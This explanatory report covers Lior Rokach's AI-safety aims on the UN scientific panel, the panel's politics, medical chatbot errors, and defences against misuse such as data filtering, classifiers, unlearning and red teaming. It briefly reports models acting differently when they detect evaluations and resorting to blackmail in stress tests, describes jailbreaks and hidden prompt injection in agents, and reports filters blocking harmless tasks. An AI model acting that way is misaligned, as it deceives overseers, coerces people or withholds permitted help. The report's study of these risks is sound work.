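# Lior Rokach's AI-safety priorities on the UN scientific panel on AI

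## The interview, the professor and the UN panel

Lior Rokach is an Israeli computer scientist at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and one of the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to assess the evidence on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. In March 2026 Rokach told the Jewish News Syndicate (JNS), a news agency that covers Israel and Jewish affairs, what he would press for on the panel. According to JNS's *Important for Israeli to be on United Nations panel on artificial intelligence*, his two aims in AI safety are to make sure that AI "operates according to its design" and to develop a control system to keep AI from doing people unintended harm.

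Rokach spoke to JNS in the first days of March 2026, though the exact day is uncertain. He said in the interview that the panel's members would meet for the first time that week, over Zoom. UN News' *‘The world is looking to you for clarity’* (2026) puts that meeting on a Tuesday, which was 3 March.

Rokach says keeping AI safe includes apparently simple things, such as giving the right medication recommendation to a person who uploads an electronic health record, and harder tasks, such as countering hacking. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models, which are AI systems trained on text to predict what comes next. All three have guardrails, which make the model refuse a harmful request or use filters to block the request or the answer. Rokach told JNS that people can get round these guardrails very easily, and he warned of terrorism and cybercrime if such a tool reaches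 the wrong hands.

He did not tell JNS what a control system would consist of. Broadly, the phrase covers every means by which people specify, monitor, correct and stop what an AI system does. Examples range from a rule that a doctor must approve each prescription to a program that watches an AI system's actions and halts it when it crosses a set limit.

Rokach also worried about Israel's ability to compete in AI. He said the country has exceptional talent but is small and cannot compete with the United States and China for compute, the processing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that developers need to train and run AI. He expected the UN panel to produce scholarly assessments and also to follow the field in real time and "raise red flags in a timely manner".

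### Safety, security and the terms around them

The following month, Rokach defined his terms more carefully in an article for The Jerusalem Report, The Jerusalem Post's magazine. He uses "AI safety" to cover design and the prevention of unintended harm, and again gives the example of the wrong medication. He uses "AI security" to cover hostile people exploiting AI for anything from impersonation and fraud to biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

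By that definition, the hacking Rokach mentioned to JNS is a security problem, yet in the interview it appears among the tasks of keeping AI safe. The mismatch may be the reporter's, since the sentence is a paraphrase and JNS elsewhere says that Rokach "focuses on safety and security". Safety and security are still worth separating because they call for different tests. A hospital can learn a good deal about medication errors by running a model on a large sample of ordinary records, but this could miss an attack, because attackers search for inputs that nobody has tried.

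Rokach says the two risks overlap. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its guardrails, involve both. The intent behind a jailbreak makes it a security problem, but it works only because of a weakness in the design. The risks also overlap in AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal by using tools such as a browser or a code runner. If an agent follows instructions hidden in a hostile web page, the attacker is to blame, but so is a design that let the agent treat text on the page as an order from the user.

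Misalignment is a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended. It can cause failures that involve no attacker and are not simple errors. Rokach classes it under safety, and in The Jerusalem Post he gives it more space than the medication example. He writes that models can change how they act when they detect an evaluation. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". He also cites stress tests by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, in which models resorted to blackmail. People who study such behaviour worry most about loss of control, where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

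Much of this concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Open-weight models add another difficulty because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, and no company can correct or switch off a copy on someone else's machine.

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, considers Rokach's first aim, AI that operates as designed, an unsolved problem. He told the General Assembly on 19 June 2026 that science has not settled how to make sure AI systems follow our instructions, according to UN Transcripts' automatic record of the session, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). He said this is "not such a big deal" with a chatbot, because a person is in the loop all the time, but it becomes a big deal with agents that do long stretches of work alone. On Bengio's account, Rokach's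 aim depends on research that has yet to succeed, because stricter use of known methods would not be enough.

### How Rokach came to the panel

The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists his research as machine learning for cybersecurity, healthcare and bioinformatics, so the two examples he gave JNS, medication and hacking, come from fields he works in. Wagenheim writes in an earlier JNS article, *Israeli computer scientist tapped for UN panel on artificial intelligence*, that he is known for designing and analysing algorithms for machine learning and data mining, the search for patterns in large datasets. Rokach comes from Holon, near Tel Aviv. He co-founded four AI companies, holds more than 20 patents and formerly chaired his university's department of software and information systems. He is now a full professor in its Institute for Applied AI Research, according to Ben-Gurion University's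 *Prof. Lior Rokach*.

Rokach heard of the panel from Israeli Foreign Ministry officials, who, he told JNS, stressed why he should apply "even if the U.N. and Israel have had some friction lately". The UN's call for experts closed on 31 October 2025, according to *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. More than 2,600 people from 140 countries applied for the 40 seats.

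The ministry's involvement did not make Rokach its delegate. He told JNS that he was not the Israeli government's candidate and that the UN itself had emphasised that he does not represent the state. Ben-Gurion University announced him as "Israel's sole representative" among the experts, but it would be more accurate to call him the only Israeli on the panel.

JNS reports that Rokach considers it critical for Israel to have a place in the forum, and quotes his point about talent and compute as the reason. He did not explain the link. A plausible reading is that a country with many AI researchers but few of the largest computers has expertise to offer and depends on AI systems built elsewhere, so it benefits from a seat where experts weigh the evidence on those systems. His April article similarly ends by saying that international cooperation and investment in people would let Israel help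 guide the technology. He can make this argument without speaking for the government, but it concerns national interest, which is in slight tension with the rule that members serve in a personal capacity.

Israel backed the panel despite its strained relations with the UN. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Cyprus welcomed the panel in a statement on behalf of the European Union and other countries, including Israel.

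### What the General Assembly created

An advisory body that UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched in 2023 recommended an international scientific panel to supply impartial knowledge about AI, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Governments accepted the proposal in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly established the panel by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote.

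That resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the rules for panel members. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they issue one summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they may add thematic briefs, short assessments of a single issue, when they see a need. They present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties, which the resolution also created. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and must keep doing so if the Assembly appoints them.

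Under these terms, the panel synthesises and analyses existing research. It has no laboratory and no mandate to build anything, so it can address Rokach's question of "how to develop a control system" only by assessing what others have tried and how well it worked. It also cannot tell governments to require such a system.

The resolution also confines the panel to the non-military domain. Bengio told the Assembly in June that the panel had left military applications alone, but that the use of AI by criminals, terrorists or other non-state actors raises security issues that are not just military. The misuse that worries Rokach therefore falls within the panel's scope.

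The panel's design is less well suited to the timely red flags Rokach hopes for. A yearly report cannot track a field that changes from month to month, and Bengio conceded that scientific evaluation will always lag behind deployment because studies take months or years. Only the panel's thematic briefs can be issued quickly. Rokach has also called the panel "permanent", but the resolution does not go that far. Under it, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, well before the current members' terms end.

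Those terms began on 12 February 2026, the day of the appointment vote, and end on 11 February 2029. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports that 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because of his links to Russian institutions, including a management post at a large state-owned bank.

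At the online meeting on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs, according to the United Nations. JNS reported that the first in-person meeting would be in June, but the members met in Madrid in April after Spain offered to host, as Okic reported for the UN's news service in *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer*. Bengio later called the Madrid meeting crucial because the members then had less than three months to agree on a structure and finish a text. They released a preliminary report on 1 July, the day of the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), and a brief on human control of AI in September. The first full annual report is due in 2027.

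### The American objection

The United States had let the resolution pass in August 2025, although at the same sitting it demanded a recorded vote on a different text and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Its public line on AI was much harder a month later. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's assistant for science and technology, telling the Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control".

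In February 2026 the US delegation asked for the recorded vote on the 40 names. Its counsellor, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, and urged the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the US also objected because it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and because it considered the UN's selection of members "non-transparent".

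Spain's representative replied that AI makes states depend on one another and requires frameworks that no state can build alone. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted the vote and asked for rules that include those countries fairly. Guterres said the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital office and UNESCO had independently reviewed the candidates.

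The charge of overreach doesn't fit the resolution if it means that the panel will regulate AI. The panel's 40 scientists may not even recommend policy, so Washington would cede no authority to them. The charge has more force against the Global Dialogue, whose co-chairs are to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for AI governance, with the panel's findings available for discussion. The American complaint about selection also has some substance. The resolution required an open call with published criteria, and three UN bodies screened the applicants, but that does not explain why these 40 were chosen from more than 2,600, and the Assembly voted on the list as a whole. Britain, which backed the panel, raised a related point when it urged members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish the rules. In June its delegate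 was still asking whether the panel would publish its methodology.

### Scientific independence and political legitimacy

Tony Oweke writes about the same problem from a negotiator's perspective. He negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, which the think tank published on 10 June 2026, he argues that a body of this type has to involve governments enough that they have reason to use its findings, but not so closely that its science loses credibility.

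He compares the panel with the UN's scientific bodies on climate change and biodiversity, where governments help to set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries, while experts remain responsible for the evidence. Involving governments slows the work, and a round of assessments takes six to seven years for climate and about three for biodiversity. The AI panel reports every year, and governments do not approve any of its work. Developing countries had wanted a modest channel for guidance and more say over nominations, but the richer countries opposed any government influence. Outside experts had split in a similar way. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) favoured involving member states deeply in the reports because that would win political legitimacy, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that an advisory council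 should review each annual report.

Oweke identifies two weaknesses in the panel. The resolution contains almost nothing on procedure, so the members had to write their own rules while they wrote their first report. The panel is also close to industry. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms, and the UN's member list shows people at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Rokach is not one of the four, but he co-founded four AI companies and so has commercial ties of his own to disclose.

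Ressa discussed the analysis nine days later at the General Assembly, with Oweke present. She credited him with naming the panel's central question, whether science can stay independent of politics and of the industry that builds AI. According to UN Transcripts, she listed the safeguards: continuing disclosure of interests, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff, and strict limits on who can enter meetings or see documents. India had warned against policy prescription, and the Group of 77 and China had asked whether the report would contain concrete recommendations. Bengio said the panel makes none because it would otherwise become politicised very quickly.

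These are serious answers, but most of them describe arrangements that outsiders cannot inspect. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* raised this problem after the July publication. It objected to members' undisclosed interests and to the panel's backers, three high-income governments and a private fund derived from technology wealth. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, whereas the climate panel keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them, so confidentiality alone would not make the AI panel unusual. But resolution 79/325 provides for no such committee, and without one or published declarations, governments have to trust what the members declare.

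The way the panel reaches agreement also limits what can be learned about any one member. Members work in seven groups, but can read other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. One group covers security and another the management and reliability of AI. Either would suit Rokach, but Bengio didn't say who sat in which group when he described them to the Assembly. Before publication, each member could sign off or record a dissent, so nobody held a veto, and nobody dissented. Ressa warned that consensus among 40 people pulls a text towards the centre, and she called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Rokach's assent to the July report therefore shows that he could accept it, but not which passages he argued for or whether he wanted stronger ones on control.

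## Medication advice from a patient's health record

When Rokach gave JNS his medication example, a similar product was already on the market. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users in the United States can connect their medical records to it and receive health advice, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026). A chatbot has to get several things right in a row to do this task, which looks simple because pharmacists do something like it all day. It can fail at any of them without an attacker, so these are failures of safety in Rokach's sense, not security.

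### From the record to the recommendation

In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman with a urinary tract infection asks a chatbot which antibiotic she should take. She uploads her health record, which shows that she is allergic to penicillin, has poor kidney function, and takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

The chatbot first has to read the record, and real records are untidy. They may list one drug under two names, or still include a drug that the patient stopped taking years ago. If her record has a normal kidney result from 2021 and a poor one from last month, a model that uses the older one will start with the wrong kidney function, even if the rest of its reasoning is correct. It also can't use information that nobody recorded, such as painkillers she buys without a prescription.

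Next, the model needs facts about drugs, including the usual dose and who should avoid them. Unless the developer has connected it to a drug database, it has to reproduce these facts from patterns it learned in training. Similar drug names are a known source of error, such as hydroxyzine, which treats itching and anxiety, and hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure.

Then the chatbot has to check the drugs against the patient's record. Doctors use all three of the following antibiotics for infections like hers, but each is a bad choice for her for a different reason. Co-amoxiclav contains a penicillin, though its name doesn't make this obvious. Co-trimoxazole strengthens the effect of warfarin, which can cause serious bleeding. Nitrofurantoin works less well and is more toxic in people with weak kidneys. A model that checks allergies and interactions but not kidney function will rule out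 the first two and recommend the third.

Finally, the chatbot has to phrase the advice. The best answer for this patient may be to ring her doctor today, because someone who can order a blood test and adjust her warfarin should make the choice. A chatbot could get all this right and still put the warning in the fifth paragraph, or word it in a way that leads her to stop taking warfarin on her own and risk a clot.

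That makes six steps, counting the three checks separately. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all six right about 94% of the time (0.99⁶), so about one answer in 17 contains a mistake. Real errors are not independent, many are harmless, and a later check can catch an earlier mistake. Even so, a model that is very good at each step can be noticeably less reliable on the full task.

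### Fluent text and factual text

The wrong answers would probably read as well as the right ones. Léon Bottou and Bernhard Schölkopf explained why in a 2025 article, *The Fiction Machine*. The panel, which includes Schölkopf, adopted their explanation in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

On this account, a language model learns templates and transformations during training. Templates are sentences of the kind it has seen. Transformations turn one sentence into another by changing the subject or tense, paraphrasing or translating, and they let the model write sentences that nobody has written before. Most transformations keep a sentence grammatical and plausible, but far fewer keep it true. Replacing the name in a true statement about one person with someone else's may make the statement false, but it will read just as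 smoothly.

Drug instructions are very vulnerable to this problem. "Take 100 mg twice a day with food" reads naturally after almost any drug name but is safe advice for only some drugs. Patients can't tell from the wording whether the advice is safe, and the panel notes that people often treat confident language as a sign of reliable facts.

The panel's most alarming medical example comes from translation, which is one of these transformations. Between seven and nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. Machine translation has changed "antibiotics" to "insecticides" in the sentence "You have been given intravenous antibiotics". It has also rendered smallpox as syphilis, and gonorrhoea as diabetes. Each wrong word is plausible in its place, and a nurse who doesn't speak the language has no way to notice the error. The panel concludes that AI systems are not ready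 for high-stakes use unless developers have adapted, constrained and tested them for the language and culture in question.

The theory explains why such errors are hard to spot, but it does not predict how often they happen, so their frequency has to be measured in tests. Developers can make these errors rarer, for instance by having a model look up a dose instead of recalling it.

### How ChatGPT Health handled emergencies

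The closest published test of a product like the one Rokach described concerns triage, the decision on how urgently a patient needs care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi, Hugo and colleagues (2026) used 60 short clinician-written cases from 21 areas of medicine and ran each under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, calls the study the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health in its article *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

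Three physicians independently set the correct level of urgency for each case on a four-step scale, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. ChatGPT Health did well on the two middle levels but badly at both ends, rating 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent. (Summaries of the study also give 48% and 35%, the shares it got right.) Overrating urgency mostly costs money and crowds emergency departments, while underrating an emergency can kill the patient.

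*ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (epocrates, 2026) reports that the product recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) but missed less obvious ones, including diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) and the early stages of respiratory failure. In some emergencies, the product recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which could be too late for either of these conditions.

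Digital Health Insights describes a case in which ChatGPT Health correctly explained the danger of a patient's symptoms of early respiratory failure, but then advised waiting. A model could make the same kind of error with drugs by correctly listing an interaction and recommending the drug anyway. Testing a model's medical knowledge, as an exam does, would miss this kind of error.

When a case was also worded to play down the symptoms, the advice shifted towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. If one answer in ten had not been urgent enough to begin with, an odds ratio that large would raise the share to more than one in two. Plenty of real patients play down their symptoms, so this may be the most worrying result in the study. The patient's race and gender had no significant effect. Messages offering help in a suicidal crisis appeared inconsistently, sometimes in lower-risk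 cases and not in higher-risk ones.

Sixty cases in 16 versions each provide less evidence than 960 different patients would. The researchers also set out to stress the product, so 52% is not the failure rate among ordinary users, and it describes the product as it was in early 2026. The test largely didn't cover Rokach's example, since it used tidy written cases instead of real records and assessed advice about urgency, not drugs. It is still fair evidence on the final step, turning medical facts into advice, and the product was unsafe at that step. Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician who directs a centre on diagnosis at the University of California, San Francisco, argues that the decisive test will be real-world triage, where he thinks human clinicians currently do better (Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*).

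### Better than doctors on average

Other studies from the same year make AI look much better than physicians. One, published in *Science*, tested o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 76 real emergency-department cases. The model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis 67% of the time, compared with 55% for physicians, as Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported in May. On questions about how to manage a patient, the part of the study closest to choosing a drug, the model scored 89% and physicians 34%. The researchers tested the model alone and with text only, so the study does not show what happens when a patient or doctor works with it. The medical reference service epocrates, in *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), advised doctors to use such models for second opinions until trials follow patients forward in time.

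In October Microsoft published a larger study in the same journal, announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, requests information, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the results arrive, which is closer to what a doctor does than receiving the whole case at once. On 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* it was right 83% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

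The physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would send many hard cases to a team of specialists. The cases were also simulated, and the study measured diagnoses, not treatment or patient outcomes. Microsoft plans to test the system on patients at a Boston hospital but has given no start date. The result is still impressive, and a patient with a baffling illness might well be better off if a doctor consulted such a system.

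That result and the triage result could both be right, since they concern different systems and tasks. More generally, an accuracy score counts every miss equally, so mislabeling a mild rash lowers the score as much as advising a patient in respiratory failure to wait. Emergencies are also a small share of the questions people ask, so a system can do terribly on them and hardly lower its average.

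As a hypothetical example, suppose one consultation in 100 is an emergency, and a chatbot dangerously understates the urgency in half of those but gives perfect advice in all other consultations. It would be 99.5% accurate and still give harmful advice in 1 in 200 consultations, or 5,000 in a million.

A million consultations is not many. Digital Health cites an OpenAI figure of around 40 million US adults a day using the tool for health advice. *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* reports that ChatGPT Health had been released only to a small group of early users, so the figure must surely cover ChatGPT as a whole. At one consultation each, those 40 million adults would reach a million in a little over half an hour.

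A harmful-advice rate of 1 in 200 is also easy to miss. Someone who tried the chatbot on 60 ordinary consultations would have about a 74% chance of seeing no harmful answer. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 200, a tester would need about 600 typical consultations in a row without a harmful answer. This is a good reason to include plenty of emergencies on purpose, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did.

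The 5,000 cases would not show whether the chatbot does more harm than good. Some of those people would have ignored its advice. Without the chatbot, others would have searched the web, waited weeks for an appointment or asked a tired doctor who also makes mistakes. The chatbot's advice should be compared with the care they would otherwise have received, and neither the triage study nor Microsoft's makes that comparison.

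### What a general chatbot is designed to do

Rokach wants AI to operate "according to its design". This standard is workable for a medical device because the maker states an intended use, such as detecting a particular eye disease in adults with diabetes, and a regulator can check whether the device does it. A general chatbot has no comparable statement for medication. Its developers designed it to give helpful, fluent answers to almost any request, so a clearly written answer with the wrong dose does not obviously depart from that design.

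A chatbot could therefore meet his first aim, by operating roughly as its developers designed it, and still cause the unintended harm that his second aim is meant to prevent. The second aim is a better test for medication advice because it depends on what happens to the patient. ChatGPT Health is an easier case than an ordinary chatbot because OpenAI offers it specifically for health. If it tells someone in an emergency to wait, it has failed at something close to its stated purpose.

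A warning that a chatbot is not a doctor won't stop people from asking it health questions. The panel reports that about one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness, though the number comes from a study of a single chatbot and may not hold for others. The panel is right that doctors can safely use this technology to save time on paperwork, but patients also use it to seek a diagnosis, where an error does far more harm.

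The panel favours task-specific AI for diagnosis, which fits existing medical regulation, and would keep general models mainly for administrative work. It also wants guardrails to keep people from drifting into using general chatbots for clinical purposes. The case for narrow tools is strong where the task is narrow. The makers of a program that checks for interactions among 1,000 drugs can test all 499,500 possible pairs against a reference list, but nobody can list everything a patient might type into a chatbot. Narrow AI has also been used in practice to help screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, though the panel adds that this worked because a care network already existed to treat the patients it found.

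One argument for general models is that patients rarely arrive with a narrow task. The woman with the infection might mention in passing that her stools have turned black. In someone on warfarin, this can mean internal bleeding, which matters more than the choice of antibiotic. A general model might prompt her for details, which an interaction checker would never do. It can also read a doctor's free-text notes and answer in the middle of the night where no doctor is available. The results for o1 suggest that general models can have the medical judgement for this, although ChatGPT Health did not reliably turn it into safe advice.

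Some evidence also comes from clinics. The panel cites a chatbot for community health workers in Rwanda, which translates to and from Kinyarwanda, and better outcomes from a similar tool in Kenya. Bilal Mateen, first author of the Kenyan paper it cites, sits on the panel. Both tools support health workers, who can catch a bad answer, so they provide little evidence about patients using a chatbot alone.

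The two kinds of AI are also less distinct than the panel's recommendation implies. One of the panel's examples of locally adapted AI is a health assistant that runs on GigaChat, a general language model. The assistant scored 93% on first-line triage, compared with 85% for a comparable foreign system.

For medication, a combination looks more promising than either kind alone. A general model could read the record and talk to the patient, a separate drug checker could block unsafe proposals, and a pharmacist could approve what is left. This would catch the co-amoxiclav and the co-trimoxazole. But the checker receives only what the model passes on. If the model gives it the normal kidney result from 2021, the checker will let nitrofurantoin through, and the pharmacist will catch the mistake only by going back to the record.

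## Guardrails against deliberate misuse

Guardrails against misuse have to stop people who are trying to get round them, and Rokach told JNS that such people succeed very easily. He had made the same point ten months earlier in *Dark LLMs* (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, 2025), a paper he wrote with three Ben-Gurion colleagues. They reported getting nearly all the leading models they tested to answer harmful requests. They use "dark LLMs" to mean models built without guardrails or stripped of them, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, which sellers advertise online for fraud and cybercrime.

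The paper is short and reads more like a warning than a full experimental report. It gives no success rates by model, so readers can't tell whether one company's guardrails held up better than another's, or measure progress since. The researchers contacted several leading providers directly and through bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Several companies never replied, and others said that flaws of this kind fell outside their programmes and suggested other channels.

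Fire and colleagues recommend five defences: cleaner training data, filters on prompts and answers, machine unlearning, continuous adversarial testing, and public awareness.

### Removing dangerous text before training

The paper recommends that developers exclude bomb-making instructions, money-laundering guides and extremist manifestos from training data. Models then have much less of this information to reveal, whereas training them to refuse questions may leave the answers in place.

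In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological threats. Their filter had two stages. A keyword search passed the more than 90% of documents that had few or no suspicious terms. A small classifier, an AI model that sorts text into categories, could then read the rest and remove what looked dangerous. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, about 8% of the total, including many harmless ones.

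The filtered models had much less knowledge of dangerous biology but did as well as before on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen text. The filtering held up for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as long as safeguards that developers add after training.

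This is the best result so far for any safeguard on a model that people can download, but it is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the 550 billion the models originally trained on, and a well-funded group with the right texts could train them on more. The models were also far smaller than frontier models, and they could still use dangerous information from other sources, such as a search tool.

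Some evidence suggests that the method works on larger models too, though it comes from AI trained on proteins instead of language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at tasks involving viruses but not at other tasks. The effect was stronger in larger models.

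Data filtering probably suits biology better than the other subjects on the Ben-Gurion list. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the UN panel's assessment. The report finds that filtering works better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and that whether a text is harmful often depends on context. A developer can remove much of virology from the training data, but money laundering is harder to filter because a bank's compliance staff and a launderer can learn from the same description of how it works.

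### Filters on prompts and answers

Fire and colleagues also want "LLM firewalls", separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. They think these should become as standard as antivirus software, and they cite products from IBM and Meta. Such a filter is usually a classifier trained on examples of harmful and harmless conversations.

Because harmful requests are so rare, most of the requests a filter flags can be innocent. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches every harmful request but also flags 1% of innocent ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag all 100 harmful ones and 9,999 innocent ones, so about 99% of the flagged requests would be innocent. If each request came from a different person and the company banned everyone the filter flagged, it would ban about 100 innocent people for every guilty one. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the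 filter would flag about 500 innocent requests alongside the 100 harmful ones.

Filters also use computing power. According to Anthropic, its first generation of classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running its models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's replacement, which screens in two stages. The first check looks at every conversation but needs very little computing, because it reuses calculations the model has already made. It sends only suspicious conversations to a slower, more accurate check. The first check can raise many false alarms, because each one uses only a little more computing and doesn't by itself lead to a refusal. The new system needs about one-fortieth of the computing that a single large classifier would need to read everything. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, while the first generation had refused 0.38%.

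Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system. None found one technique that got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. This is hard to reconcile with Rokach's "very easily", at least for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the test covered. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result doesn't show how well filters stop fraud or ordinary crime.

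A developer can also make a filter safer by letting it block more innocent requests. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026. When a filter flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model, so the user may still get an answer. Security Buzz's *Frontier AI Just Got a Kill Switch for Hackers* reports that this happened in about 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05%, since a session can contain many requests and these filters covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that the model rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post, according to SC Media.

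Biology was the most extreme case. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch because it preferred a very broad filter to holding the model back for weeks or months. In August it retrained the filter on more detailed rules, which cut the number of biology requests going to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. The requests no longer diverted included everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. For two months, a defence against biological weapons had made the model less useful for the kind of health advice Rokach wants AI to get right. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

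Users can at least work around a false alarm if they know about it. Anthropic hid one set of Fable 5's safeguards, which limited help with developing frontier AI models. It later made them visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

### Unlearning, testing and public awareness

In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further to suppress its knowledge of one subject while trying to preserve everything else. In one version, circuit breaking, the training scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text while keeping its processing of harmless text the same. Fire and colleagues hoped that perfected unlearning could quickly remove dangerous abilities from models already in use.

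The results of unlearning have been disappointing. Bengio and colleagues report that it can make a model substantially safer, but often doesn't last and can damage other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undo existing safeguards of this general type. A likely reason is that the training hides knowledge without deleting it. *Position* (2026) argues that people overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models.

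As the Ben-Gurion researchers point out in their paper, no update can erase a model that someone has saved on a laptop, so even perfect unlearning would not do everything they hoped. Unlearning is more useful as an extra layer of protection. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking helped when the prompt contained dangerous information, a case where data filtering is weak.

Continuous adversarial testing, or red teaming, means employing people to attack a system throughout its life and fixing the weaknesses they find. Anthropic, for example, designed its newer filters to address weaknesses that testers found in the old ones. Testers can prove that a weakness exists but not that none remain. Bengio and colleagues describe a public initiative that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers train their models to resist known attacks, and attackers look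 for new ones. Attack success rates have fallen but remain fairly high.

Fire and colleagues also wanted developers to publish test results and reward people who report flaws. Companies had told them in 2025 that their finding was out of scope. In 2026 Anthropic opened a programme for outside researchers to report ways past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and it drafted a scale for rating their severity. The rating depends on how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. A technique that made a model reveal Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been rated serious in December 2021, before other tools could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The programme partly addresses Fire and colleagues' complaint, though only for one company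 and one subject.

The last recommendation, public awareness, has the weakest support. Fire and colleagues want governments and educators to treat models without guardrails as seriously as unlicensed weapons, and to restrict casual access, especially for minors. Education might help potential victims recognise fraud, but Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence that it protects people from manipulation by AI. People who know a lot about AI or use it often are just as likely to be deceived. Awareness also does little to stop determined criminals, who already know these tools exist.

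### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

When a company hosts a model, it runs the filters on its own computers, and any fix reaches every user at once. People who download an open-weight model can leave out the filters, train the model to stop refusing, and keep using the old version after the developer releases a safer one. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has a copy can share it again.

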